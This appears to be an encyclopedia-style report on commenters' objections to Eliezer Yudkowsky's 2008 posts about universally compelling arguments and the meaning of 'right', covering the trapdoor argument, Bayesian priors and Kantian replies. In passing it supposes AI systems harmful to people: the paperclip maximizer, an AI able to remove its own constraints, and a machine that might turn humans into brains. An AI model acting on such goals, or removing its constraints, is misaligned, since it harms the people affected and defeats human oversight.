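# Objections by commenters to Yudkowsky's 2008 posts on universally compelling arguments and metaethics

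## The 2008 posts and the people who answered them

In the summer of 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published a long series of posts about morality on the blog Overcoming Bias. In June, he argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument, moral or otherwise, could persuade every possible mind. *The Meaning of Right*, published about a month later, set out his theory of what the word "right" means. Readers objected to both posts, mostly in the comments and sometimes on their own blogs. Some replied that nobody had ever believed in universally compelling arguments. Others held that a moral claim can be true without persuading everyone, or that his theory of "right" was relativism under another name. Yudkowsky answered many of them, sometimes with a new post, and people who read the exchanges years later have continued to disagree about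 who had the better arguments.

The dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and whether there are moral facts. This is separate from asking which acts are right, since two people can agree that theft is wrong and still disagree about what makes the sentence "theft is wrong" true, or whether anything does. Moral realists think some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Moral relativists think such claims are true only relative to a person, a group or a standard, so "theft is wrong" might be true for one society and false for its neighbour. Error theorists think moral claims purport to state objective facts but that there are no such facts, so anyone who sincerely calls theft wrong is mistaken, just like someone who calls a person a witch. The dispute is very old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) opens with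 the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who noticed that one person thinks bad what another thinks good and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

Yudkowsky's readers also had a stock example, the paperclip maximizer. This imagined agent can be as capable as one likes, but its only terminal value (something valued for itself, not as a means) is the number of paperclips. It can learn physics, make long plans and avoid errors of logic, but it cares about human beings only so far as they help or hinder the supply of paperclips. The example was useful because the agent's indifference to people does not come from stupidity. In the comments under *The Meaning of Right*, one reader asked another whether he thought he could persuade such an agent to value human life, or thought it could not exist. Someone else imagined a paperclip maximizer no cleverer than a thirteen-year-old and asked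 whether a decent person should let it have a bale of wire.

### Why a writer on AI took up metaethics

Overcoming Bias started in 2006 as a group blog about systematic errors in human judgement and how to correct for them. By 2008 its two main writers were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They disagreed openly on the blog, and a few months after the metaethics posts they had a long debate about the future of AI that later filled a book.

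Yudkowsky, who is self-taught and has no university degree, worked for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute some years later, summarised the worry behind its work that an AI able to improve itself might become too powerful for people to stop it from achieving its goals, and that the result could be a disaster if those goals differed from ours. Yudkowsky called an AI that would avoid this "Friendly AI".

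On this view, it matters a great deal where such a machine's goals come from. Some people Yudkowsky had argued with expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out the true morality by itself, whatever its programmers had put into it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he called this an even worse failure than trying to program a single great moral principle. He was gentler with those who hoped that an AI left free might arrive at virtue, a mistake he said he had made himself in 1996. If some argument could persuade any mind at all, a builder could perhaps leave the machine to find it. Otherwise, somebody has to specify what the machine should care about, and then needs some account of what they are trying to specify. This engineering concern led him to a question that philosophers normally discuss without reference to machines.

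Yudkowsky wrote in *The Meaning of Right* that he had once been among the sceptics who suspect that the goodness of human happiness might be a self-serving delusion, like the supposed justice of slavery. He addresses several of the posts, more or less openly, to his younger self.

### The posts

Yudkowsky published fifty posts in the forty-eight days from 24 June to 10 August 2008, according to GreaterWrong, a site that displays the contents of the discussion forum LessWrong in a different format. On 16 July he published one titled "Posting May Slow", but the next went up two hours later, and he kept posting at least once a day until 2 August. Some of the fifty posts are about probability or the safety of physics experiments rather than morality, and one is about the novels of Lawrence Watt-Evans.

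Yudkowsky posted as part of his job, but he also seems to have been working out what he thought by writing. When Hanson asked for a short summary of the theory, Yudkowsky agreed that it needed one but said he thought it wiser to write first and summarise afterwards, since otherwise he was never quite sure what there was to summarise. The posts therefore depend heavily on one another. He began *The Meaning of Right* by naming nine earlier posts that it continued or followed, ended the list with an ellipsis, and disclaimed responsibility for the confusion of anyone who started there. Readers who objected in June were responding to the opening of a theory whose main statement was still a month away, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing what came later.

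Yudkowsky also wrote new posts to answer particular readers. *Morality as Fixed Computation* begins by quoting one reader's attempt to sum up his position, and *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* responds to another reader's objection. The posts below did the most to provoke or answer the objections. The comment counts are from GreaterWrong and include comments added years later.

| Date (2008) | Post | Subject | Comments |
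|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | *No Universally Compelling Arguments* | Whether any argument could persuade every possible mind | 60 |
| 30 June | *The Moral Void* | Whether a person could still choose to help others if there were no morality | 111 |
| 29 July | *The Meaning of Right* | The theory of what "right" means | 156 |
| 8 August | *Morality as Fixed Computation* | A second explanation of the theory | 50 |
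| 10 August | *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* | A fable about creatures who care which sizes of pebble heap are correct | 110 |
| 10 August | *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* | Whether the theory leaves room for people to be wrong and to disagree | 133 |
| Later in August | *No License To Be Human* | Whether being human is what makes our judgements right | – |

Dates are in universal time, so a post published in the small hours, such as *The Meaning of Right*, appeared the previous evening for American readers. The busiest thread of those weeks is under another post, *What Would You Do Without Morality?*, a one-minute read published on 29 June that has 186 comments.

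### What survives of the comments

Overcoming Bias showed comments in a single list, in the order they arrived. Commenters could not reply directly to a particular comment, so they opened with the name of the person they were answering ("Roko:", "@Prase"). Two or three conversations often overlapped, and an answer might appear a dozen comments below its question.

In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts and their comments moved to LessWrong, the forum that grew out of his writing on the blog. LessWrong allows nested replies, and people kept adding them to the old threads, so the discussion under *The Meaning of Right* comes from different periods. It includes an exchange about whether a person's values would settle on one answer after hearing every argument, regardless of the order. One participant remarks that the post lacks a "metaethics" tag and was hard to find, which almost certainly dates that part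 of the exchange to the LessWrong years. Volunteers reran the whole series in 2012 with a new thread for each post, and in the one for *Morality as Fixed Computation* a reader praises one of the 2008 comments. An objection to these posts may therefore date from the week of publication or from several years later, which matters when judging whether Yudkowsky could have seen it when he wrote.

Names are a worse problem, because many archived copies have lost the signatures of the 2008 commenters. In those copies, an author is identifiable only if somebody replied by name. Replies under the June post identify Roko, Prase, TGGP, Phil Goetz, Mike Vassar, James Andrix and Richard Hollerith, among others. The sharpest comment there, which protested that nobody had ever held the view under attack, remains unattributed in those copies because no one in the thread addressed its author. One commenter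 signed as "Unknown" and, after a complaint about the number of anonymous and unknown people in the discussion, explained that there was only one of him.

The posts and threads also changed while people were arguing. After the first objections to *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky added a section on whether morality holds for every mind or only for human ones, so the earliest commenters had read a shorter text than the current one. In the same thread, he announced that he would from then on delete the parts of comments by Caledonian, a persistent and abrasive critic, that he judged to have no content. Others protested that Caledonian had a point. It is now hard to judge what the deletions removed.

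Some of the argument took place on other blogs. Roko and Hollerith, who commented on the June post, said they would explain their views on their own blogs, and Richard Chappell already wrote about such questions on his.

### Who the objectors were

Of the objectors, Chappell had the clearest claim to professional training. In 2008 he was a graduate student in philosophy at Princeton, still some years from his doctorate, and had been writing the blog *Philosophy, et cetera* since 2004. He knew the literature on the questions Yudkowsky was approaching from outside the field. Yudkowsky wrote *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* in reply to him.

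*Morality as Fixed Computation*, dated 8 August, opens with a comment by Toby Ord, who also took part. Yudkowsky writes that "Toby's a pro", so if Ord had not understood, the explanation needed another try. The EA Forum's entry *Toby Ord* describes an Australian philosopher, formerly a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who founded the charity-pledge organisation Giving What We Can and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. Most of this came after 2008. Ord knew Yudkowsky's technical subjects as well as ethics, and elsewhere on the blog he argued about Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of a computer) and about whether any measure of simplicity can avoid an arbitrary choice of machine.

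A short exchange under *The Meaning of Right* suggests how different Ord's and Yudkowsky's backgrounds were. Yudkowsky had been calling his subject "metamorality", and Ord pointed out that everyone else calls it metaethics. Yudkowsky adopted the standard term, though he said it still sounded wrong to him.

Hanson was the other academic among the regular participants. He is an economist who had earlier studied physics and the philosophy of science, and in these threads he mainly asked Yudkowsky to say plainly what he was claiming.

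Most of the other commenters were apparently not philosophers. Many are known only by a pseudonym, with no training on record, and their comments suggest varied backgrounds. One cleared up a confusion about the theory by comparing it to a device in functional programming, and observed that not everyone has studied Lisp, Scheme or Haskell. Another was seriously considering a career in neurosurgery. Under the June post, one commenter admitted knowing nothing about AI, and another, who had once taken a course in the philosophy of AI, did not recognise the notation. A few had evidently read some philosophy on their own. Roko described himself as a moral realist at heart, and a reader of *The Meaning of Right* thought the theory came straight from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume.

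Several of the objections that philosophers would recognise came from commenters with no known training, who posted them in the thread before Yudkowsky had finished the series. They were writing in their spare time, while Yudkowsky was paid to produce a new post nearly every day. Hollerith told the June thread that he had spent more than twelve hours on a reply and would not be posting it. He had first thought Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, then decided that the two of them might be dividing up the subject differently, and he doubted that he had time to keep following the series.

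## The argument that no argument persuades every possible mind

Yudkowsky wrote *No Universally Compelling Arguments* partly for readers troubled by the idea that some possible mind would go on disagreeing about whether murder is wrong, or whether the sky is blue, no matter what anyone told it. Most people find this more disturbing than an opponent who is ill-informed or stubborn, and Yudkowsky suspected the reason is that it seems to turn "the sky is blue" into an arbitrary personal opinion. He wanted to convince them that such minds are possible, and that whatever makes a belief more than an opinion must come from something other than universal agreement.

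Yudkowsky argued in two ways that no argument persuades every possible mind. The first argument, from the number of possible minds, is much weaker than the second, from the fact that minds are physical systems. He also offered an explanation of why people resist the conclusion.

### Counting the minds

Yudkowsky had introduced the counting argument a day earlier in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He asked readers to picture mind design space, the set of all minds that could physically be built, with the human species as a tiny dot inside it. On this picture, someone who asks what "AIs" will do is treating nearly everything outside the dot as a single tribe.

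To put a number on the space of possible minds, Yudkowsky considered only those that can be fully specified in a trillion bits. A string of that length can take two to the trillionth different values, a number about 301 billion digits long. A universal claim, "all minds m: X(m)", means that every one of these minds has some property X. A single exception makes it false, so it has two to the trillionth chances to fail. An existential claim, "exists mind m: X(m)", needs only one example to be true, so it has as many chances to succeed. The claim that a particular argument would persuade every possible mind is universal, and Yudkowsky cautiously concluded that there "would seem" to be at least one possible mind that doesn't accept the argument.

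A LessWrong participant later explained why the number of possible minds should matter. Suppose any given mind has an even chance of accepting the argument. The probability that two minds both accept it is then one quarter, and the probability that ten all accept it is below one in a thousand. The even chance was only an illustration, since any probability below one shrinks towards zero if you multiply it by itself enough times, as it would with two to the trillionth minds.

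### Why the count proves less than it seems to

This multiplication assumes that each mind has some chance of refusing and that minds refuse or accept independently of one another, but either assumption could be wrong. A later commenter under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gave the example of the claim that all the numbers from one to a trillion are positive. The claim has a trillion chances to be false, yet it is true. Being on the list guarantees that a number is positive, and the commenter suggested that being a mind might likewise guarantee accepting certain arguments.

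Some months after *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* appeared, a reader commented there that counting possible minds refutes a universal claim if the property corresponds to one particular bit of the specification. If X means "the thousandth bit is a 1", half of all the strings lack X, so the claim that every mind has X is false. Higher-level properties need not behave like this. The reader's example was the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, and no mind that fits into a trillion bits is an exception. The reader admitted that this holds for everything and not just for minds, and so offered a second generalisation, that any input changes a mind's state, which is not true of a rock. An earlier commenter had proposed another rare universal, that no intelligent being can predict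 its own actions. Either example could be disputed, but one good example is enough to show that a universal claim can be true of a vast space.

One commenter correctly replied that Yudkowsky had qualified his statements. He claimed only that a mind could have "almost any kind of logically consistent property", which is compatible with theorems such as Turing's. But this qualification also allows a believer in universally compelling arguments to say that no mind can consistently reject the right one.

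A weaker objection to the count is that two to the trillionth is the number of strings, and most strings presumably don't specify a mind. A commenter under the June post pointed out that leading AI researchers had once thought systems built from Boolean symbolic logic were the most promising place to look for artificial minds, and said he believed there were no minds there. He inferred that minds are very sparse in the space we imagine. They may be, but even if only one string in a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) specifies a mind, the number of minds still has about 301 billion digits.

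In May 2013, a LessWrong reader who had spent some years studying Kant's ethics raised the most careful objection to the form of the argument, asking in an open thread what he was missing. He took the premise to be that any universal generalisation over minds is very unlikely to be true. The premise itself seemed to him to be such a generalisation, in which case we should reject it by its own standard. If we weakened it to exclude itself, it might no longer cover universally compelling moral arguments either.

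Others replied that he had misread the premise, which generalises about properties rather than minds: for most properties X, not all minds have X. He accepted the correction, which means that the premise does not apply to itself, but then noticed that the corrected premise no longer supports the conclusion. Similarly, most prime numbers are odd and 2 is prime, but it does not follow that 2 is odd. He doubted that it even follows that 2 is likely to be odd.

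His main opponent answered in terms of probability. If all you know about a number is that somebody picked it at random from the primes, you should expect it to be odd until you learn that it is 2. Similarly, until you know more, it is reasonable to think that a randomly chosen property is probably not one that all minds share. The first reader replied that people who believe in a universally compelling argument have not drawn it at random. They think something about minds makes acceptance unavoidable, just as something about 2 makes it even. His opponent conceded that the counting argument does not refute universally compelling arguments, and only means that you should not believe you have one without a good reason.

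That verdict seems right. The count puts the burden of proof on anyone who makes a claim about all minds, which is useful because people make such claims carelessly, often by imagining what they would do themselves. *Mind design space is wide*, a later summary on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that Yudkowsky wrote for, claims little more than this. It describes a universal claim about all possible AIs as "much more dubious" than a claim about at least one. This comparison can hardly be wrong, because if every AI has a property then at least one does, so the universal claim can never be more probable.

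### The trapdoor

Yudkowsky's physical argument starts from the premise that any thought has to happen in some physical system, so a mind's assent to an argument is a physical event. This argument does not depend on how many minds there are. He asks us to imagine a mind in which one transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind has just accepted a persuasive argument. We could build a second mind almost identical to the first, but with a tiny trapdoor under the transistor. At the same moment, a little grey man climbs out of the trapdoor and sets the output to −3 volts, and the second mind dissents.

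The grey man breaks no law of physics, because the builder put him there. For the argument to persuade the second mind too, something has to stop him. Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman whom nobody built into the system. She climbs out of nowhere and strangles the grey man, because the argument is so compelling that the transistor has to output +3 volts. He thought that believing in universally compelling arguments amounts to believing in the blue woman. He wrote that compulsion is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments.

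Given any argument and a mind that accepts it, the trapdoor produces a mind that does not. (If no mind accepts the argument, it is already not universally compelling.) The 2013 objection therefore does not affect the trapdoor. We can find out whether 2 is odd by dividing it by two, without estimating from other primes. The trapdoor is a similarly direct check, and it produces an exception, where the count could only make one likely. Participants in the 2013 discussion described versions without any little people. One imagined a mind that runs a copy of another mind and gives the opposite verdict on what is true. Another proposed a simple mind that automatically rejects every argument.

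A later commenter under the June post, puzzled by the imagery, asked how the grey man differed from the blue woman, and why there couldn't be a perfectly good cause that made her come out every time. There could be such a cause in a particular machine, since a builder can install a blue woman as easily as a grey man, and that machine will then assent to the argument. But an argument is universally compelling only if she comes out in every machine, including those whose builders left her out. To show that it isn't, Yudkowsky needs only one machine where the grey man makes it reject the argument.

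The more serious objection concerns the word "mind". One commenter in 2008, apparently Mike Vassar judging by a later reply, described an upload (a copy of a person's mind running on a computer) attached to a small voice-recognition device. Whenever anybody asks the upload whether the sky is blue, the device resets it to the state it was in after it was earlier asked whether the sky is green. No argument about the colour of the sky could persuade this system. But the commenter would call only the upload a mind, and considered the device outside interference. Phil Goetz agreed that Yudkowsky was using "mind" to mean something like any computable function, when he should have meant a control program for an agent that pursues goals in the real world.

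The philosopher Simon Evnine argues for a related restriction in *The Universality of Logic*. He holds that any rational creature must have certain logical abilities, against those who think it a purely empirical matter which ones it has. He sets out conditions that are plausibly necessary for rationality and argues that any creature meeting them must have certain logical concepts and be able to use them. If he is right, a machine that merely rejects everything is not a rational creature, so the restriction excludes the simplest examples from 2013.

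This still doesn't give us an argument that persuades every mind. A creature can have a logical ability and sometimes fail to use it, as people often do, so Evnine's conditions seem compatible with a grey man who comes out only once. We could define "mind" so narrowly that any system that rejects the argument doesn't count as one. Every mind would then accept the argument, but only because of the definition, and the builder could still build the systems it excludes. Yudkowsky had complained the day before about people making this move. Vassar's objection has some force against a gadget that is visibly separate from the reasoning it disrupts, but less against a mind that disagrees because of how it ordinarily reasons, like the one in the barrel example below.

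Goetz also suggested that real-world conditions would limit the variety of minds. A mind that has to look after itself or compete for resources cannot be just anything, and he thought that sufficiently intelligent AIs might vary even less than humans do. Under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a later reader complained that Yudkowsky had ignored this sort of convergence, and expected advanced minds to share traits such as altruism and curiosity. Another, writing after advances in machine learning, argued that a generally capable AI would need an accurate model of the world, so with enough evidence it would tend to believe that the sky is blue. He did not think this would give it human values. These claims about which minds are likely to exist matter to anyone building one, but they are compatible with the trapdoor argument, which only requires that a mind with a trapdoor be possible.

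### The ghost in the machine

Yudkowsky thinks people resist this simple physical argument because they imagine a ghost in the machine, with a core of pure reasonableness that any valid argument would convince. They think of programming a computer as giving instructions to a human servant, who might find them unreasonable and hand them back. If there were such a ghost, there could be universal arguments. A builder could fill the machine with mistaken code, and the ghost would overrule the code once it heard the right argument or worked it out alone.

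Yudkowsky had dealt with this picture before in his post *Ghosts in the Machine*. Many people who hear about Friendly AI object that an AI able to modify its own source code would remove any constraints on it. Yudkowsky asked where that decision would come from. If the code makes the AI want to keep the constraints, nothing else in the AI could want them gone. In the June post he allowed that programmers might deliberately design an AI to review its own code and perhaps hand it back to them. But the programmers would also have designed how it does the reviewing.

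An exchange in the comments illustrates the diagnosis. Roko proposed giving an AI extensive knowledge of what humans think is right and wrong, then letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would be running while it made that judgement, and where the code came from. Roko answered that some code would of course be running, but other code might have written it under the influence of data from the world. The chain would lead back to a programmer, but no human could trace it. Another commenter, Unknown, agreed with Roko and argued that a human brain uses the same machinery to judge that murder is wrong as it uses to multiply, so an AI that understands things in general would also understand ethics, without needing a ghost.

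Neither of them openly relied on a ghost, and Prase's reply did not mention one either. Prase argued that an AI needs some ethical assumptions to start from, and that if people can build one that concludes that murder is wrong, they can build an equally intelligent one that concludes the opposite. Unknown accepted this, but added that real programmers would not choose assumptions at random. They would give the machine assumptions and ways of arguing that they found acceptable themselves. Roko did not accept Prase's argument, because he doubted that ethics and intelligence are independent.

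The ghost may explain why some people believe in universally compelling arguments, but it is not a reason to think they are wrong. Someone can think that all minds must share certain logical abilities without believing in a ghost. The refutation has to come from the trapdoor example, and the ghost explains why that example is surprising.

### Red and white balls

In Yudkowsky's other example, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and must estimate the probability that the next ball will be red. The answer depends on their prior, the probabilities they assigned before seeing the evidence.

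One reasoner uses Laplace's rule of succession, assuming that each draw has a fixed probability of coming up red and that, at the start, every value of that probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r red balls in m draws, the probability of red on the next draw is then (r+1)/(m+2) (Zabell 1989). For 4 red balls in 5 draws, this is (4+1)/(5+2), or 5/7.

Yudkowsky then says he can show us another mind that also obeys Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and that arrives at 2/7. He does not say what this mind believes about the barrel, so this report supplies an example. Suppose the mind is certain that the barrel began with six red and six white balls and that nobody puts a ball back after drawing it. After the five draws, two red and five white balls remain, so the probability of red is 2/7.

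If the white ball comes last, the two reasoners' probabilities for red on the next draw go as follows.

| Balls drawn so far | Laplace's rule | Certain of six red and six white |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 red | 2/3 | 5/11 |
| 2 red | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| 3 red | 4/5 | 1/3 |
| 4 red | 5/6 | 1/4 |
| 4 red, 1 white | 5/7 | 2/7 |

They start with the same number and see the same balls, but every draw moves them in opposite directions. Both apply Bayes's rule correctly. To find the probability that the next ball is red, each takes the probability they gave in advance to the five observed draws followed by a red ball, and divides it by the probability they gave to the five draws alone. With the balls in the order shown, the first reasoner divides 1/42 by 1/30 and gets 5/7, while the second divides 1/154 by 1/44 and gets 2/7.

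These two may simply have different information about the barrel. Zabell explains that Laplace's picture amounts to drawing from an urn with infinitely many balls, and that the philosopher C. D. Broad reworked the analysis in 1918 for a finite urn without replacement. Somebody who had watched the barrel being filled could tell the first reasoner about it, and the disagreement would disappear. But an odder mind also arrives at 2/7, by treating every red ball as a sign that the next will be white. A commenter under *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, a 2007 post by Yudkowsky about urns like these, wrote a few lines of code for it that subtract Laplace's answer from one. This mind has no inside information to share. It gives some probability to every possible sequence of colours, so no run of balls can contradict it or stop it from learning backwards.

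In the comments on that post, Yudkowsky said that Bayesian updating guarantees a kind of consistency but not correctness. Five maps of a city, he said, may agree with one another and still be wrong. A mind that starts by giving every sequence of balls the same probability will update faultlessly and never learn anything. A commenter addressed as Barkley objected that, except under special conditions, people with a bad prior should still reach the right answer if they see enough evidence. Yudkowsky replied that Barkley was assuming they all agree on how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis. If they disagree about that too, their beliefs may never converge.

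### The philosopher of perfect emptiness

Yudkowsky wrote that many philosophers instead conclude from such examples that Bayesian reasoning is arbitrary, since you can construct a prior that leads from given evidence to any conclusion you like. He thought they were asking for something impossible, an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness" who begins with no assumptions and whom a good enough argument would convince. He saw this student as another version of the ghost. He argued that a mind stripped of every assumption, including its prior and its ways of drawing conclusions, would be something like a rock, which no argument can persuade of anything, rather than a perfectly impartial thinker.

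Under the June post, one reader asked what was so special about Bayesian reasoning if it was only one of many possible ways to revise beliefs. Another compared it to classical logic, where conclusions follow from premises but you can always deny the premises. Bayesian reasoning likewise takes you from prior probabilities to updated ones but doesn't determine which priors you start with.

A later commenter thought that Yudkowsky had conflated two ideas. The ghost comes from how people imagine the self, whereas the empty philosopher is an ideal of how people ought to reason, so showing that no machine contains a ghost does not show that the ideal is a bad one. The distinction is fair, but the rock example does not depend on the ghost. An ideal reasoner who starts from nothing has no rule for getting from one thought to the next, so even as an ideal it cannot recommend anything. The same commenter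 asked how Yudkowsky could then consider himself superior to a religious believer who relies entirely on faith, since both start from assumptions they cannot prove. The barrel example shows that reasoners need a starting point and that different starting points can keep them from agreeing, but it leaves open whether one starting point is better than another. Yudkowsky called the prior behind 2/7 "less 'reasonable'" but did not explain why.

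### How far the conclusion reaches

The trapdoor establishes that for every argument there is a physically possible system that hears it and does not assent. "Compelling" here means that the argument actually causes assent. It follows, as Yudkowsky says near the end of the post, that if validity, justification or objectivity exist, they cannot consist in persuading every physically possible mind. They also cannot rest on a chain of reasons that would persuade a perfect emptiness.

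Yudkowsky grants that some sequences of argument might compel any neurologically intact human, though he says this is hardly the same thing, philosophically, as compelling every possible mind. One reader asked what difference it would make if we could convince all humans but not an AI. It makes a practical difference to someone building an AI, because the machine may lack whatever makes humans persuadable.

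The conclusion also does not settle whether the dissenting system is right. The grey man changes what a mind accepts without giving it a reason to change, and a mind that rejects a sound proof because of him is presumably mistaken. The June post therefore leaves open whether every rational mind is committed to certain moral conclusions even when it rejects them, and whether a moral claim could be true even if it cannot persuade everyone.

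## The reply that an argument need only move rational minds

The trapdoor example shows that every argument will fail to persuade some physically possible system. One commenter under *No Universally Compelling Arguments* asked who "not made of straw" doubts that irrational minds are possible, when we come across them every day. For this commenter, the view worth attacking was that some arguments would compel any sufficiently rational mind. The little grey man doesn't refute that view, because a mind that rejects a good argument only because of him isn't reasoning well.

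Chappell is an obvious candidate to have written this unsigned comment, because he defended much the same view in August. But the point would occur to many people who have read some moral philosophy, so the resemblance is not enough to attribute the comment to him.

Another commenter answered that few people, if any, would explicitly claim that their arguments should convince everyone, but that most people argue as though they should. This is partly right, since people do keep repeating an argument to someone it has failed to persuade. But when the listener still disagrees, they usually decide he is being unreasonable, which is also what they would decide if they had expected to persuade only reasonable listeners.

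Yudkowsky's better defence was that he had named people he was arguing against. He wrote that Marc Geddes and the novelist John C. Wright dreamed of commands that no "sufficiently advanced mind" could disobey, and he complained that the third book of a trilogy by Wright spends tens of pages on a morality that must persuade any AI. A reader, James Andrix, then said that this was almost his own position. He thought that any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI would adopt his great moral principle, provided nobody had given it other goals. The principle was, very roughly, that you should increase your ability to think about morality. Andrix argued that an AI with no goals has no more reason to do nothing than to do anything else, and that thinking better would help with almost any goal it might later adopt. He didn't offer this as a way to make AI safe, and he admitted that such a machine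 might decide to turn us into efficient brains. His proviso exempts the paperclip maximizer, which already has a goal. It is also not clear why a mind with no goals would prepare for goals it might have later.

So the opponents were real, but they were already talking about advanced or rational minds. In principle, a builder can put a trapdoor into an advanced mind as well as a simple one. This refutes the prediction that every advanced machine will obey, but not the claim that a machine that disobeys is making a mistake.

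Later summaries repeated only the prediction. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] No Universally Compelling Arguments* reproduced one from the LessWrong wiki, which concludes that no argument "will convince every possible mind". This is correct, but some readers thought it hardly worth stating. One of them, apparently Caledonian, called the point "utterly trivial" in another thread, because you can build a system with any relationship between input and output. You could even build a generally rational mind that fails only when a particular person makes a particular argument. He added that this is no reason to stop looking for valid arguments.

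### Being committed and being persuaded

A later commenter thought that Yudkowsky's real opponent was the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who believed that moral requirements come from reason itself. Kant is a good test of the straw-man charge because he was a serious philosopher who did not think that everyone would be persuaded.

Most advice depends on what the listener wants. "If you want to catch the train, leave now" gives you no reason to leave if you decide not to travel. Kant called requirements like this hypothetical imperatives. A categorical imperative binds every rational agent, whatever that agent wants. Kant thought moral requirements are categorical. We still judge, for instance, that a man ought to pay his debts when we learn that he has no wish to be honest.

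It is not obvious how there could be such a requirement. Kant introduced the idea in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, where he argued more or less by elimination. If the requirement is to bind agents whatever they want, its content can't come from anything that only some of them want. He thought that once we set aside every particular object of desire, only the form of a law remains, which is that it holds for everyone. He concluded that the requirement must be to act only on principles that you could at the same time will as a law for everyone.

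In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he can't. His principle is that anyone short of money may make such a promise. If everyone acted on that principle, nobody would believe the promises, and he couldn't get his loan. He therefore can't will the principle for everyone while also relying on it.

Kant meant this to apply to any being that acts for reasons, human or not. The reader who criticised the counting argument in 2013, and who had studied Kant's ethics, explained this step by comparing reasons for action with evidence. If several minds have exactly the same evidence for a claim, you can't coherently think that it gives you a reason to believe the claim but gives the others none, because reasons apply equally to all reasoners. He thought that if you have a reason to act that makes no reference to your preferences, every other reasoner must have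 it too.

If Kant is right, the borrower is committed to condemning his own promise whether or not he ever admits it. People have commitments of this kind outside ethics too. A man who believes that the shop shuts at five and that it is now half past five is committed to its being shut, even if he is setting out to buy milk there. He may not have put the two beliefs together, or he may refuse to, but the conclusion still follows from them. Likewise, a mind with a trapdoor that stops it from drawing a conclusion is still committed to that conclusion. Kantians can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky said about physical systems.

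But the man in the coat is committed only because of two beliefs he happens to hold, and someone who thinks the shop shuts at six would not share his commitment. Kantians need a commitment that every agent has just by being an agent, and the paperclip maximizer makes it hard to see what that would be. It could will that everyone turn things into paperclips, so its main principle seems to pass Kant's test. Tricking people into handing over their wire does worse on the test, since the trick works only because most people keep their word. A Kantian would object that the maximizer is making an exception of itself, but the maximizer could agree and ask what is irrational about an exception that produces more paperclips.

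Kant also expressed the requirement as a demand to treat people as ends and never merely as means, which would rule out the maximizer's plans. The commenter who brought him up thought this formula "cryptic enough to sound cool but be meaningless". The commenter argued that if it means giving equal weight to the desires of all rational minds, it amounts to utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that satisfies those desires best overall. Kantians would reject that reading, but they would still have to explain why a rational agent must regard others as ends.

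The philosopher Michael Titelbaum describes rationality as consistency among an agent's attitudes, its evidence and whatever else its reasoning takes into account. He observes that one doesn't expect requirements of this sort to make particular beliefs irrational for their content alone, though he grants that some philosophers, most famously Kant, have argued that reason places specific requirements on our intentions and actions. It would be surprising if consistency alone could require an agent to keep its promises, but Kant's defenders think it can, once we see what acting for a reason involves.

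### Whether rejecting an argument could be incoherent

Those who replied to the 2013 reader asked what "committed" meant. One asked him to "taboo" the word, which on LessWrong means restating a claim without the disputed term, and to do the same with "compelling" and "rational". The reader said that "compelling" should mean something other than persuasive, because otherwise Yudkowsky's conclusion was trivial and nobody of significance had ever denied it.

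His opponent suggested that a mind is committed to a claim if it would believe it after reflection, given accurate information and much more intelligence. The opponent doubted that any moral claim would meet this standard even for all humans, and was sure that none would if the minds included paperclip maximizers. But a Kantian need not accept the suggestion, because it turns commitment back into a prediction about what minds would believe under better conditions.

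The reader then defined a universally compelling argument as one that no mind with coherent beliefs has reasons to reject. He took this to mean that a mind could think the argument false only by believing a contradiction. Many minds might still reject it. His opponent mentioned a tape recorder that shouts "2 + 2 = 5!" for eternity, and the reader said that such a mind, if it is a mind, doesn't have consistent beliefs.

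The opponent replied by describing a mind that starts out strongly convinced that the argument is false and is willing to give up any belief that conflicts with this, including the principles of logic and probability, so that it ends up coherent. The reader answered that you can't always choose which side of a contradiction to drop, because a mind holds some beliefs, or is committed to them, simply by being a mind. If rejecting an argument conflicts with one of those beliefs, no mind can coherently reject it. The Kantian argument needed the same assumption, and the reader acknowledged that he was biting a bullet by making it.

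His example was the law of non-contradiction, which says that a claim and its denial can't both be true. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if the law were false, we could prove anything, including the law itself. He concluded that the law is true either way. He mentioned that the philosopher Graham Priest disagrees. Priest holds that some contradictions are true and rejects the rule that everything follows from a contradiction, which the proof needs. The opponent objected that the reader was using logic to become certain of one part of logic, after admitting that he was not even 90 per cent sure that logic works the way he thinks it does. Someone with a bad concussion, the opponent said, might be equally certain that "if bananas then clocks" makes sense.

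Even if the reader was right about the law, that wouldn't establish much in ethics. Saying that murder is fine is appalling, but it isn't obviously a contradiction. The opponent argued that a mind can have any preferences and still be coherent, and that what it should do always depends on its preferences, so no statement about what it should do could meet the definition. The reader replied on Kant's behalf that nothing in the word "should" requires a preference. Most uses of it do involve one, he said, but Kant thought there was a single exception, and anyone who disagrees needs to give an argument. This is fair, but the Kantian also needs an argument, which would have to show that someone who says murder is fine contradicts himself.

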